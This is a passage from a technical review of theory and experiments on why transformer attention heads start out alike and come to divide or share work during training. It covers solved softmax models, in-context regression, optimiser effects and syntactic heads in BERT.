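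Neither result concerns specialised heads. In EM, a data point's shares in the clusters sum to one, so a larger share in one cluster means less for the others. Softmax imposes the same trade-off between positions within a head, but not between heads, whose outputs the layer adds together. An EM-like account of how heads specialise would need some other source of competition between them. Agarwal and colleagues leave training with several heads as an open problem.

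### Simple solutions and modular solutions

A preference for small weights can favour separate heads, for example when blending two unrelated output-value parts raises their nuclear norm. But in the example with $v_1+v_2=2$, it favours sharing. A preference for sparsity favours neither in that example, because the sum of absolute values is 2 for (2, 0), (1, 1) and every other split without negative numbers. Even when sparsity leaves some heads unused, each remaining head may still perform several unrelated functions.

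Low rank is also distinct from modularity. Eight identical heads with rank-one matrices have low rank, but seven of them are redundant. A previous-token head that copies the identity of every possible token may need a high rank, even though it has a single clear job. Sparsity and low rank coincide with modularity only when each nonzero entry or component corresponds to one job and different jobs are in different heads.

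Sharp attention comes closer to explaining specialisation, at least when the jobs require different positions. In the earlier task, two heads have to combine the patterns $A_1$ and $A_2$, with shares *p* and 1 − *p* in the first head and *q* and 1 − *q* in the second. If each pattern puts all its weight on a single, different position, and each head also has to attend to a single position, then *p* and *q* can only be 0 or 1. The loss rules out *p* = *q*, so the heads must specialise. But this argument assumes sharp attention, and the theorem proving that sharp attention emerges even when it doesn't lower the loss covers only one attention pattern.

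Heads with sharp attention can also be redundant. In another experiment by Varre and colleagues, each token alone was enough to identify a sequence's class. Changing a single token often flipped the prediction of a model with one head, but this became harder with more heads and layers because different heads attended to different tokens. These heads were differentiated but not specialised, since they all used different tokens to do the same task.

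In another case, adding a head made the division of labour less clear. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* describes a task in which a special token indicates whether the model should retrieve the token one or three positions back. A model with one head was always correct on sequences like those in training, and the head's positional preferences clearly differed between the two modes. A model with two heads was just as accurate, but neither head alone accounted for the retrieval from three positions back.

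Theorems about one head cannot predict such outcomes, because they don't cover how several heads divide the work. If we extend the first model of Tarzanagh and colleagues to several heads, each with its own fixed output vector, the loss is lowest when each head selects the token that scores highest under its vector. Heads with the same output vector select the same token and are redundant, while heads with different vectors may select different tokens. But the vectors were fixed before training, so the division of labour was too. To explain how training divides the work, a theory has to let the output vectors of several heads change together.

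## Why do heads start out alike, and what makes them separate?

The heads of a layer are interchangeable, so early in training the loss pushes them all in much the same direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes their later divergence as symmetry breaking, in which units with equivalent roles in the architecture acquire different functions. A small initial difference has to start this process, and how much it matters depends on how the weights combine.

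### How much a head start matters

As an illustration, suppose two heads together supply a single number. Head *i* contributes $c_i$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-c_1-c_2)^2$, so every split that adds up to 1 is equally good. In the first version, each contribution is a product of two weights. If these two weights start out equal, gradient flow keeps them equal, so we can call both of them $w_i$ and write the contribution as $w_i^2$. With $e=1-c_1-c_2$ for the remaining error, gradient flow gives

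$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=e\,w_i.$$

The weights of both heads grow by the same percentage at every moment, so a starting ratio of 2:1 between their weights persists. The heads' contributions end at 80% and 20%, as in the earlier example of ranks that grow one at a time.

In the second version, each contribution is a product of three equal weights, $w_i^3$. Now

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=e\,w_i^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{w_i}\right)=-e.$$

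The larger weight grows by the larger percentage. The reciprocals of the two weights fall at the same speed, so the gap between them never changes. If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the gap is 100 − 50 = 50. When training ends, the first weight is close to 1, so the reciprocal of the second is about 51 and the second weight is about 0.0196. Its cube is less than 0.00001, so the first head supplies more than 99.99% of the total.

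| Starting weights | Final split, two factors | Final split, three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 80% / 20% | 99.999% / 0.001% |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 80% / 20% | 99.5% / 0.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 80% / 20% | 95% / 5% |

With three factors, the outcome also depends on the initial size of the weights, because smaller weights have further to grow, which gives the lead more time to compound.

The loss is the same for all these splits, so adding a third factor is enough to bias training strongly toward one head learning the whole function. This is still not a division of labour, because the example has no second function for the other head to learn. Neither version describes a softmax head exactly. Even when its query-key weights are zero, a softmax head passes on the average of the tokens, so its output-value weights can grow before its attention changes.

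### A fast shared phase and a slow split

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) solve a model with several softmax heads. Each sequence contains *L* tokens of random noise in *D* dimensions. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal is a weighted sum of a few hidden directions, or features. The features are the same in every sequence, but their weights vary.

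Each head *h* has one trainable vector $k_h$ and scores each token by its dot product with that vector. The model averages its heads' outputs. It has no trainable output-value parts, so one head cannot subtract what another adds, unlike the heads in the blended pairs from earlier examples.

When *D* is very large, the loss depends on only a few quantities, which physicists call order parameters. The main ones are the alignments

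$$m_{hf}=k_h\cdot k_f^\star,$$

where $k_f^\star$ is the direction of feature *f*. The others form a symmetric matrix *r* that describes the parts of the head vectors unrelated to any feature. With two heads, two features and 10,000 dimensions, 20,000 trainable numbers reduce to seven: four alignments and three independent entries of *r*. If the learning rate is small enough for the noise of SGD to average out, these seven numbers follow gradient flow on the loss. Simulations of SGD in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

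In one test, the first feature had the same weight in every sequence, while the weight of the second was positive or negative at random. Both heads began to align with the first feature by about time 1, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Their alignment with the second stayed near zero until about time 10, when the heads separated.

The delay occurs because the second feature averages to zero, so the loss has no slope in its direction when the heads know nothing about it. Only the curvature of the loss matters there. For ordinary softmax, sequences of at least three tokens and small alignments, the change in loss from learning such a feature is approximately

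$$(a_1+a_2\lambda_f)\Big(\sum_h m_{hf}\Big)^2-a_3\lambda_f\sum_h m_{hf}^2,$$

where $\lambda_f$ is the variance of the feature's weight and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are positive constants. If two heads move in opposite directions, their alignments sum to zero, the first term vanishes and the loss falls. If they move in the same direction, the first term makes the loss fall by less or even rise. This makes sense for a feature with a random sign. Two heads that both look for the positive version tend to miss the negative one, whereas with one head for each sign, one of them can find the token either way.

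Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the initial alignments are only about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, where η is the initial length of the head vectors. The difference between the heads grows exponentially from there, at some rate *c*, and becomes substantial after a time of about

$$\tau\approx\frac1c\log\frac{\sqrt D}{\eta}.$$

With η = 1, increasing *D* from 10,000 to a million raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 6.9, so the heads take only about 50% longer to separate. Sagitova and colleagues prove that the separation time is of order log *D* if the average signal and the initial weights are small. They also conjecture that the time divided by this logarithm approaches a fixed value as *D* grows, which would make the separation a sharp phase transition. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument and 100 simulated runs per setting.

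The initial difference between the heads can come from their random starting weights or from the noise in SGD. Batch noise can't separate identical heads, as argued earlier, but these heads have different random parts from the start, so the same batch can push them in slightly different directions. In this account, the noise only provides the first small difference, which the curvature of the loss then amplifies.

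The heads in this model therefore separate because separating lowers the loss. The model explains why the separation comes late and looks sudden, but it is not an example of an optimiser favouring one arrangement over others with equal loss.

### Distinct heads with mixed features

When several features average to zero, the heads learn them one after another, starting with the one that varies most. They learn features with equal variance together. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training slows down near each of a series of saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. The mathematical analysis covers the beginning of this process, and the account of the later stages is based on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions.

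One might expect each new feature to get its own head, as happens in some solved models of in-context regression. With ordinary softmax, the heads learn combinations instead. Four heads and two features give this pattern:

| Head | Alignment with feature 1 | Alignment with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Positive | Positive |
| Second | Positive | Negative |
| Third | Negative | Positive |
| Fourth | Negative | Negative |

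The first feature splits the four heads into two pairs. When the second feature grows, the curvature of the loss works against repeating the same split, so each pair splits again. With three features and eight heads, the numerical solution shows all eight combinations.

Each of these heads responds best to a different kind of signal, but every head is involved in detecting every feature. The heads are therefore differentiated but not specialised if the parts of the task are the features, although each head does have its own part if the parts are the possible combinations of signs.

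The mixing depends on how the layer normalises attention. In ordinary softmax, the weights of each head sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still contributes noise. Sagitova and colleagues compare this with a version they call Bayes-softmax, which divides by a total over all heads:

$$\sigma_{h\ell}=\frac{e^{\chi_{h\ell}+b_h}}{\frac1H\sum_{h'}\sum_{\ell'}e^{\chi_{h'\ell'}+b_{h'}}}.$$

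Here $\chi_{h\ell}$ is the score that head *h* gives to token ℓ, $b_h$ is a learned bias for the head, and *H* is the number of heads. Suppose one head scores two tokens 4 and 0, while another scores both 0. With ordinary softmax, the first head puts 98% of its attention on the first token and the second head puts 50% there, for an average of 74%. With Bayes-softmax and no biases, the first token gets about 97% of the total, because the first head's higher score gives it more weight.

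Bayes-softmax heads each tended to learn a single feature with one sign. This normalisation creates the competition between heads that was missing from the EM-like account of attention. Letting heads switch off does not seem to be enough to separate them. Heads still learned mixtures of features when Sagitova and colleagues used softmax-1, which adds a constant to each head's denominator so that its attention can shrink toward zero.

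The loss may favour single-signal heads under Bayes-softmax. If the signal can take only a fixed number of values, a Bayes-softmax layer with one head for each value can reach the lowest possible error. Ordinary softmax cannot bring the error to zero if both positive and negative signals occur, however strong the signals are.

A test with handwritten digits gave a similar contrast. The model had ten heads, and each sequence had five patches of noise, one of which also contained a faint digit from MNIST, a standard image collection. When the heads' vectors were plotted as images, every ordinary softmax head showed a mixture of several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads showed clearly distinct digits. Both alternatives to softmax also had lower errors. The digits are real, but the task is still artificial because nearly everything else is noise.

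Sagitova and colleagues pruned models with eight heads and four features, rescaling the output after each removal. They could remove about four heads with little loss of performance, leaving roughly one per feature. Removing more heads hurt the softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax models more than the ordinary ones, which suggests that the ordinary heads divided the work less strictly. An uneven initial split did not always last. In some runs, too many heads moved towards the same role at first, and one later switched, which evened out the numbers. So the random start affects which head gets which role, but minimising the loss can still correct the overall arrangement.

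### From competition to cooperation

The heads studied by Yüksel and colleagues have trainable output-value parts, so blended heads can match separate ones. The earlier two-token example is a small version of their task. In the main experiment, the next token depends on the last twelve, divided into three groups of four. The process averages the tokens in each group, multiplies each average by a fixed matrix, adds the results and draws the next token from a softmax over 50 possible tokens. The matrices have sizes 28.9, 17 and 10, so the most recent group matters most.

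A one-block transformer with three heads learned the groups in order of importance. Its attention was uniform at the start, but by step 60 all three heads attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive, because the heads all learn the same pattern, and the later phase cooperative.

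They also trained transformers that could use only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of each restricted model in turn. So at each stage the model was learning both which tokens to attend to and what to do with the information, rather than settling one first.

To analyse this process, Yüksel and colleagues simplify the task. Each group becomes a single position, the tokens are uncorrelated, the model minimises squared error, and the attention of each head depends only on position. Let $s_k$ be the attention pattern of head *k*, $V_k$ its output-value part, $A_k^\star$ the correct matrices and $s_k^\star$ the patterns that attend to the correct positions. The loss is then a constant plus

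$$\frac12\Big\|\sum_k V_k\otimes s_k-\sum_k A_k^\star\otimes s_k^\star\Big\|_F^2.$$

The product $V_k\otimes s_k$ is a stack with one matrix per position, equal to $V_k$ times the attention on that position. Training has to make the heads' stacks add up to a target stack, a problem known as tensor factorisation.

This formula explains the shared first phase. If attention starts out uniform and the output-value parts start at zero, the output-value parts change first, and each head acquires a small mixture of all the correct matrices. Attention then starts to shift. The pull toward each position is proportional to the square of the size of its matrix, minus an amount common to all positions. Before that subtraction, a matrix 1.7 times as large as another exerts 2.89 times the pull. The pull is the same in every head, so they all move toward the most important position.

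Theorem 1 covers heads that start out exactly identical. If their attention and output-value parts are initially at least as well aligned with the most important feature as with any other, gradient flow ends with every head attending only to that feature's position, and each of the *h* heads applies $A_1^\star/h$. No head handles the other features. A companion result shows that heads whose initial differences are at most ε stay close to the path of identical heads for a time proportional to log(1/ε).

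The shared endpoint is a saddle. Identical heads share one attention pattern, so they cannot apply different matrices to different positions. This is why the earlier simplified model, whose heads all started with the same weights, learned only its first pattern. When Yüksel and colleagues drew its initial attention weights at random from the interval [−*u*, *u*], it learned the other patterns too, but more slowly when *u* was smaller.

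If the heads differ slightly at the start, one eventually separates from the others. Suppose this head has started to learn the second matrix, so that its output-value part includes $0.3A_2^\star$, but still has 90% of its attention on the first position. It then adds an unwanted $0.27A_2^\star$ to what the layer applies to the first position. The other two heads can cancel this by each acquiring $-0.135A_2^\star$. As the separating head shifts its attention to the second position, the correction becomes unnecessary and fades. Yüksel and colleagues found these temporary negative components in simulations of the simplified equations and in the stripped-down transformer trained on the original task. The components are better evidence for their mechanism than the stages alone, which other mechanisms could also produce.

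The same account may also explain why some heads are redundant. Heads leave the first pattern one at a time, each to learn a new feature, and the rest keep the first pattern. With eight heads and three features, two heads would leave and the other six would all handle the most important feature.

### A choice among equal predictions

Identical heads can't solve the task, so minimising the loss requires them to separate. Heads whose attention patterns differ but still overlap can make correct predictions, so the loss doesn't explain why the heads separate completely. Training nevertheless recovered the patterns with no overlap, and the proof of Theorem 4 gives a possible reason.

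The theorem follows one head as it leaves the others, assuming that the others always adjust at once to correct for it. The first step of the proof shows that the head approaches a family of solutions in which it puts a share ρ of its attention on the second position and the rest on the first. For a layer with two heads, the family includes these cases:

| ρ | Attention of the departing head (first / second position) | Its matrix | Matrix of the head that stays |
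|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% / 25% | $4A_2^\star$ | $A_1^\star-3A_2^\star$ |
| 1/2 | 50% / 50% | $2A_2^\star$ | $A_1^\star-A_2^\star$ |
| 1 | 0% / 100% | $A_2^\star$ | $A_1^\star$ |

The head that stays attends only to the first position. In the middle row, it applies $A_1^\star-A_2^\star$ to that position. The departing head adds half of $2A_2^\star$, which is $A_2^\star$, to each position, so the layer applies $A_1^\star$ to the first position and $A_2^\star$ to the second. The other rows give the same totals. Weight decay on these matrices would favour the last row, as in the earlier example of blended heads, but the theorem does not include weight decay.

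The second step shows that training moves along this family to ρ = 1, the fully separate solution. At first this seems impossible, because the gradient is zero everywhere in the family. But training approaches the family without quite reaching it. The departing head still has a little attention on other, irrelevant positions, and while that remains, its attention to the first position keeps shrinking. If *a* is its attention to the first position and Γ measures its attention to the irrelevant positions, then late in training, apart from error terms with a finite total effect,

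$$\frac{d\log a}{dt}\le -C\,\Gamma,$$

for some positive constant *C*. Both effects weaken over time, so *a* could in principle stop shrinking before it reaches zero. The main difficulty in the proof is to rule this out. It shows that Γ disappears so slowly that its total over time is infinite. If Γ fell like 1/*t*, for example, its total would grow like log *t*, without limit. That drives log *a* to minus infinity, and *a* to zero.

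This is the closest result so far to an implicit bias toward separate heads in the strict sense. All members of the family make the same predictions and no penalty favours any of them, yet gradient flow still converges to the one in which each head performs a single function. A single attention pattern similarly tends to become sharp without a reward for sharpness, but here several heads have to adjust to each other.

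The mechanism requires the departing head to start with some attention on the irrelevant positions. Softmax with finite scores never gives a position exactly zero attention, so this is a mild condition when such positions exist. The proof would not apply to a task with only two positions and two features, because neither position is irrelevant. It also gives no rate, and the last of the overlap may take very long to disappear.

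Theorem 4 also has more restrictive assumptions. The correct matrices must be orthogonal to each other and differ in size. The departing head must already lean toward the second feature at least as much as toward any later one, and the loss at its initial state must be lower than at the shared saddle. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the head never returns to the first position. Yüksel and colleagues show that small changes near the saddle can satisfy the starting conditions.

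The assumption that the other heads adjust at once is an approximation. When Yüksel and colleagues restarted the simplified equations at the beginning of each stage, the results closely tracked a simulation of all the heads. But their guarantees for the full system hold only for a limited time, while the choice within the family happens as time goes to infinity. The proof therefore does not establish that the full system always ends with separate heads.

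Theorem 4 also covers only some of the possible blends. In the two-head example with mixing shares *p* and *q*, the equally good solutions filled a square except for its diagonal. The theorem's family of solutions is one edge of that square, where one head already has a pure pattern. This edge is important because the shared first phase leaves all the heads focused on one position before any of them shifts away from it. The theorem doesn't cover training that starts from two thoroughly blended heads.

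All of this theory concerns gradient flow on unlimited data, so the bias it describes doesn't depend on the noise in SGD. The amount of data can also affect how many patterns a model learns. Catteau and colleagues distinguish this statistical cause of specialisation from the dynamics of training.

The experiments are less idealised. The main ones used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which might have favoured separate heads. But removing the weight decay barely changed the learning dynamics, and plain SGD produced the same qualitative stages, so neither weight decay nor the choice of optimiser is likely to explain the outcome. The behaviour also persisted when the order of importance was reversed, so that the most distant group mattered most, and when the weights within each group were uneven. However, Yüksel and colleagues do not report how many repeated runs ended with fully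 separate patterns, so the claim that heads separate "consistently" is not quantified.

The results were less uniform when the groups overlapped. In one variant, the three groups covered positions 5 to 8, 3 to 6 and 1 to 4 back from the next token, so some positions belonged to two groups. Models still learned in stages, but models with three and four heads learned the patterns in different orders. Several sparse solutions can fit such a task, and the starting weights and the matrices can influence which one training finds. In natural language, the information that different heads could use probably overlaps too, so a preference for sparse attention may still leave several ways for heads to divide the work.

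## In solved models of in-context learning, does each head take one task?

In the models discussed so far, the correct rule was the same in every sequence. In-context learning is different because the rule changes from one sequence to the next, and the model has to infer it from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers have solved several small models of this kind. In one proof, each task gets its own head, but the starting weights already determine which head gets which task. When heads start from ordinary random weights, they often work in pairs, and one pair may handle several tasks.

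### Regression inside the input

The standard test problem is linear regression. Each sequence contains *L* examples, each an input vector $x_\ell$ with a label $y_\ell$, followed by an unlabelled query $x_q$. If (1, 0) has the label 3 and (0, 1) has the label −1, the coefficients are 3 and −1, and the correct answer for (2, 1) is 5. The coefficients change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to learn a procedure for finding them and can't memorise them.

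A simple procedure is to weight each label by how similar its input is to the query:

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{L}\sum_{\ell}y_\ell\,(x_\ell\cdot x_q).$$

This is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero, with step size η. An attention head can do something similar. It gives each example the score $\omega\,x_\ell\cdot x_q$, averages the labels using the resulting attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output weight μ. The sensitivity ω belongs to the head's query-key part, and μ belongs to its output-value part.

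### One head for each task

In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) give each example several labels, one per task. Each task uses its own group of inputs. With 30 inputs and three tasks, the first label might depend on the first ten inputs, the second on the next ten, and the third on the last ten. The coefficients change with every sequence, but the groups stay the same. Each head has a sensitivity and an output weight for each task.

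The proof covers gradient flow on unlimited data, with at least as many heads as tasks. During a slow warm-up, the head with the largest output weight for a task pulls ahead of the others. If $\omega^*$ and $\mu^*$ belong to this head and $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ to another, then approximately

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\mu^*}{\mu_h}\propto \omega^*-\omega_h,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\omega^*}{\omega_h}\propto \mu^*-\mu_h.$$

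All heads start with the same sensitivity. The head with the largest output weight gains sensitivity faster than the others, which in turn makes its output weight grow faster. Halving the initial sensitivity doubles the warm-up time. After the warm-up, the loss falls quickly, and each task ends up with one head that supplies nearly all of its answer. If there are more heads than tasks, the extra heads become idle.

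Separate heads have a clear advantage over a single head. A higher sensitivity helps a head to pick out relevant examples, but it also concentrates attention on fewer examples, so less of the noise in their labels averages out. This cost grows exponentially with the sum of the squared sensitivities. A single head has to divide one budget of sensitivity among all the tasks, while separate heads each have their own. For *H* equally difficult tasks, the lowest loss of a single head and the loss of *H* trained heads are approximately

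$$\frac{1}{1+r}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1+Hr},\qquad r=\frac{L}{e\,\varphi\,d},$$

as shares of the loss from always answering zero. Here *d* is the number of inputs, and φ is 1 plus the ratio of noise to signal. With ten tasks and *r* = 10, the losses are 1/11 and 1/101, so the single head does about nine times worse. The ratio approaches *H* as the number of examples grows.

### The starting weights assign the tasks

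The theorem requires that, for each task, one head start ahead of the others by a fixed fraction. An assumption in the appendix adds that no two tasks share a leading head. Each task therefore already has its own head in the initial weights, and training amplifies this assignment.

This is a demanding condition. If chance alone chose the leading head for each task, the condition would hold half the time with two tasks and two heads, but only about once in 2,800 draws with ten of each. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the condition fails. In the warm-up equations, heads compete for each task almost independently of the other tasks, so nothing at that stage would stop one head from leading on two.

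The heads' weight matrices must also start out aligned with the groups of inputs. Chen and colleagues justify this by showing that the best single-head solution has the same alignment, and they prove that gradient flow preserves it. That makes the assumption reasonable for the final weights, but it doesn't show that training from random weights would produce the alignment. The proof explains how heads with small initial leads on different tasks come to specialise in them, but not why they would have those leads.

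### Positive, negative and dummy heads

In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) first trained on a single task from ordinary random weights, using five inputs, 40 examples per sequence and the Adam optimiser. Each head soon settled into the simple form with one sensitivity and one output weight, and these two numbers always had the same sign.

A positive head attends more to examples that resemble the query and adds their average label to the prediction, while a negative head attends more to examples that point away from the query and subtracts their average label. Some models also contained dummy heads, with both numbers close to zero.

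A small example shows why opposite signs help. Suppose the correct rule is *y* = 2*x* and the examples are *x* = 1 with label 2 and *x* = 0 with label 0. For the query 1, a positive head with a sensitivity of 0.1 puts 52.5% of its attention on the first example and gets an average of 1.05. A negative head with a sensitivity of −0.1 gets 0.95. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the overall mean of 1, which doesn't depend on the query, and leaves 0.1, which the output weights can scale up. For the query 0, both heads get exactly 1, so the difference is 0, the correct answer, whereas a single head would still output the mean multiplied by its output weight.

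The loss measures this benefit. He and colleagues show that, apart from unavoidable noise in the correct answer, it is approximately

$$\Big(1-\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\sum_{h,h'}\mu_h\mu_{h'}e^{d\,\omega_h\omega_{h'}},$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The first term is zero when the prediction has the right overall size. The second term is the error from relying on a limited number of examples, and heads of opposite sign partly cancel each other's contributions to it. A trained single head had a sensitivity of 0.52 and an output weight of 1.42, while a trained pair had sensitivities of about ±0.13 and output weights of about ±3.5. Putting these values into the formula gives a loss of about 0.28 for the single head and 0.12 for the pair.

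More heads bring almost no further improvement. In one model with four heads, one was positive, two were negative and one was a dummy. The output weights of the two negative heads added up to about −3.5, the same as the weight of the single negative head in the two-head model. To minimise the loss, the positive output weights must add up to a particular total and the negative ones to its opposite, but each total can be split among its heads in any way. Heads with the same sensitivity have identical attention patterns, so they differ only in their output weights.

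Little in training would remove these copies. Early on, ω and μ each grow at a rate proportional to the other, as in the earlier example, where each contribution was a product of two factors and the initial ratio between heads persisted. He and colleagues attribute dummy heads to the randomness of optimisation and note that a model with many heads may have none.

### Two tasks, shared or separate

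The benefit of opposite signs also changes the comparison in the multi-task model. The loss there has a similar form, so we can compare arrangements that the theorem does not consider. For two equally difficult tasks with separate inputs and *L* = 10φ*d*, it gives approximately these shares of the loss from always answering zero:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| One head for both tasks | 21% |
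| Two heads, one for each task | 12% |
| Two heads of opposite sign, both serving both tasks | 9% |
| Four heads, a pair of opposite sign for each task | 5% |

The last two values assume very small sensitivities. Two heads reach a lower loss by sharing both tasks than by taking one each. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who prove only that the trained model comes within a constant factor of the lowest loss in a class of symmetric arrangements. The shared pair reaches their lower bound for two heads. Gradient flow can't find it from their starting point because the pair needs a negative sensitivity. All the sensitivities start positive and change in proportion to their current size, so none can become negative.

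In this case, the specialised solution has a higher loss than a shared one, and the model reaches it because of its starting weights. The specialised solution outperforms a single head because it has a second head, which the model could use in other ways.

He et al. found the shared arrangement in training. They used six inputs and two tasks, one that depended on inputs 1 to 4 and another on inputs 3 to 6. In a model with two heads, the heads formed a single pair that served both tasks and put more weight on the two inputs the tasks shared. With four heads, each task got its own pair. With three, the arrangement varied between runs. In one case, a head was positive for the first task and negative for the second, and the model still solved the two tasks as if it had a separate predictor for each.

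The four-head result might involve an implicit bias. If the sensitivities are small, the loss depends only on the heads' total contributions to each task. Four heads could therefore each serve both tasks by taking the four possible combinations of signs, like the ordinary softmax heads of Sagitova and colleagues. For tasks with separate inputs, this mixed arrangement has approximately the same loss as two separate pairs, and the same total squared sensitivities and output weights. Training still produced separate pairs, but the tasks in the experiment overlapped, which gives separate pairs a slight advantage unless the sensitivities are close to zero. Repeating the experiment with separate inputs would be a cleaner test.

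### One direction of variance at a time

A single regression task could also be split among heads. The inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, and a model can learn to use these directions one by one. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this in attention without the softmax and found that how training proceeds depends on whether each head stores its query-key part as one matrix or two.

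When each head has one merged matrix $U_i$ and an output weight $v_i$, the layer depends only on the sum $\sum_i v_iU_i$. If training starts from small weights, the loss stays on a plateau and then makes a single abrupt drop. One head could learn the whole task. With several heads, the gradient for each head's matrix is proportional to the same error matrix, so the heads end up with nearly the same matrix at different scales and are redundant in the same way as the copies within a sign.

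Practical transformers keep the query and key matrices separate. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector $k_i$ and one query vector $q_i$, and the layer depends on

$$\sum_i v_i\,k_iq_i^{\top}.$$

Each head can now handle only one direction, so a task with *D* directions needs at least *D* heads. The number of functions at which training can stall rises from two to $2^D$, one for each set of directions the model might have learned. In an example with four heads and four directions, whose variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four steps. At each step, one head's key vector aligned with a new direction, starting with the direction of largest variance. All six runs, each with different random starting weights, stalled at the predicted losses. Zhang and colleagues also saw single and multiple drops in loss with softmax attention.

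Part of the explanation for the difference is that a merged head contributes a product of two factors, while a head with separate vectors contributes a product of three. With three factors, as in the earlier example, a small lead grows until one head supplies almost the whole component.

The loss requires four heads here, but it does not require each head to take one of the natural directions. Suppose there are two directions and the required sum has entries 2 and 3 on its diagonal. Two specialised heads can supply one entry each. Two blended heads can give the same matrix:

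$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient is zero at both the separate and the blended solution, because the heads sum to the target in each. Training from small weights still led to heads with one direction each. This is better evidence of an implicit bias toward separate heads than the multi-task theorem is, since the blended solution has the same loss and the starting weights do not assign directions to heads. The analysis assumes that the other heads barely change while one grows, and simulations support this assumption.

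The result may not carry over to larger heads. In this model, a head with several key and query vectors still has a single output weight. Once the head has learned one direction, that weight is large, so its remaining vectors can grow sooner than those of an unused head. Zhang and colleagues found that giving heads more vectors shortens some of the plateaus. The mechanism that leads the smallest heads to learn separate directions could therefore lead a larger head to learn several.

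The loss explains much of what these models learn. Having heads of both signs lowers it, and minimising it takes several heads when each can hold only one direction. When another head would not lower the loss, training leaves copies or idle heads. The exceptions are the multi-task proof, where the starting weights lead to a worse solution, and the smallest linear heads, where training reaches one of many equally good ways to divide the work.

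### The optimiser and the order of learning

Under a simplified version of Muon, all the heads learn at the same time instead of one by one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* derives this by replacing each head's full matrices with a few relevant vectors. That simplification changes the optimiser's dynamics, but the heads still learned together in a simulation without it.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the timing less. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and it uses the gradient from that point. This steers training away from minima where small changes in the weights raise the loss sharply. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, compared it with gradient descent in the linear model of Zhang and colleagues. For small ρ, and under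 a mild condition on the curvature of the loss, both methods stall at the same points. While a head is learning a direction of variance λ, its output weight *v* grows early on at a rate proportional to

$$\lambda^2v^2\ \text{ under gradient descent},\qquad \lambda^2v^2-\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\lambda^2v\ \text{ under SAM}.$$

SAM slows the learning of every direction. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that it also makes the learning times more even, because it slows the strongest directions by a slightly larger percentage. But the proof requires ρ to be smaller than about 0.87 times the starting weight, and within that limit the effect can be tiny. For example, with variances of 0.4 and 0.1, a starting weight of 0.01 and ρ at half its permitted maximum, if early learning ends at half the final weight, the weaker direction takes 16.09 times as long as the stronger one under gradient descent and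 16.06 times as long under SAM.

The difference was easier to see in simulations. Over 25 runs, SAM produced more evenly spaced drops in the loss and a lower median test loss. Gradient descent gave a similar result when the training data contained extra copies of the examples the model learned late, so the data can also change the pace. These comparisons concern when the model learns each direction. Since the stalling points are the same for both methods, the comparisons give no reason to expect SAM to favour dividing the work between the heads differently.

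## Does the amount of data decide whether heads specialise?

Most of the theory so far assumes unlimited data, so a model that trains longer also sees more examples. This makes it hard to tell whether heads specialise because training has run long enough or because the model has seen enough data. Catteau and colleagues separate the two by training on fixed datasets of different sizes. In their solvable model, heads specialise once the dataset is large enough, because the minimum of the training loss changes. In the language model BERT, heads that follow grammar also appear only with enough data.

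### Syntactic heads in BERT

BERT learns by filling in masked words. Catteau and colleagues trained a small version, with four layers of eight heads each, on datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Each sequence had 128 tokens, so the largest dataset contained about 7.7 million tokens. Every run took 10,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, which is about 43 passes through the largest dataset and 2,560 through the smallest. The same words stayed masked on every pass, since masking new ones would in effect have added data.

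The attachment score measures how well attention follows grammar. In a standard grammatical analysis, almost every word depends on another word, called its parent. In "the dog chased cats", the parent of "the" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" is "chased". For each word, the test picks the word a head attends to most, then counts how often that word is the parent. It also checks the opposite direction, using the attention each word receives. With 32 heads and two directions, there are 64 candidates, and the model's score is the highest among them.

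The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. In longer runs on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, the score jumped during training only if the dataset was large enough, so the threshold lies between 5,000 and 60,000. Models with too little data overfitted early. The four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size.

A higher score does not necessarily mean that the heads have divided the work. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced this way of testing heads. In a larger BERT model, the best single head found the parents of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Heads did much better on some individual relations. One linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*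 (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) also found heads that tracked individual relations, but none that was clearly good at grammar as a whole.
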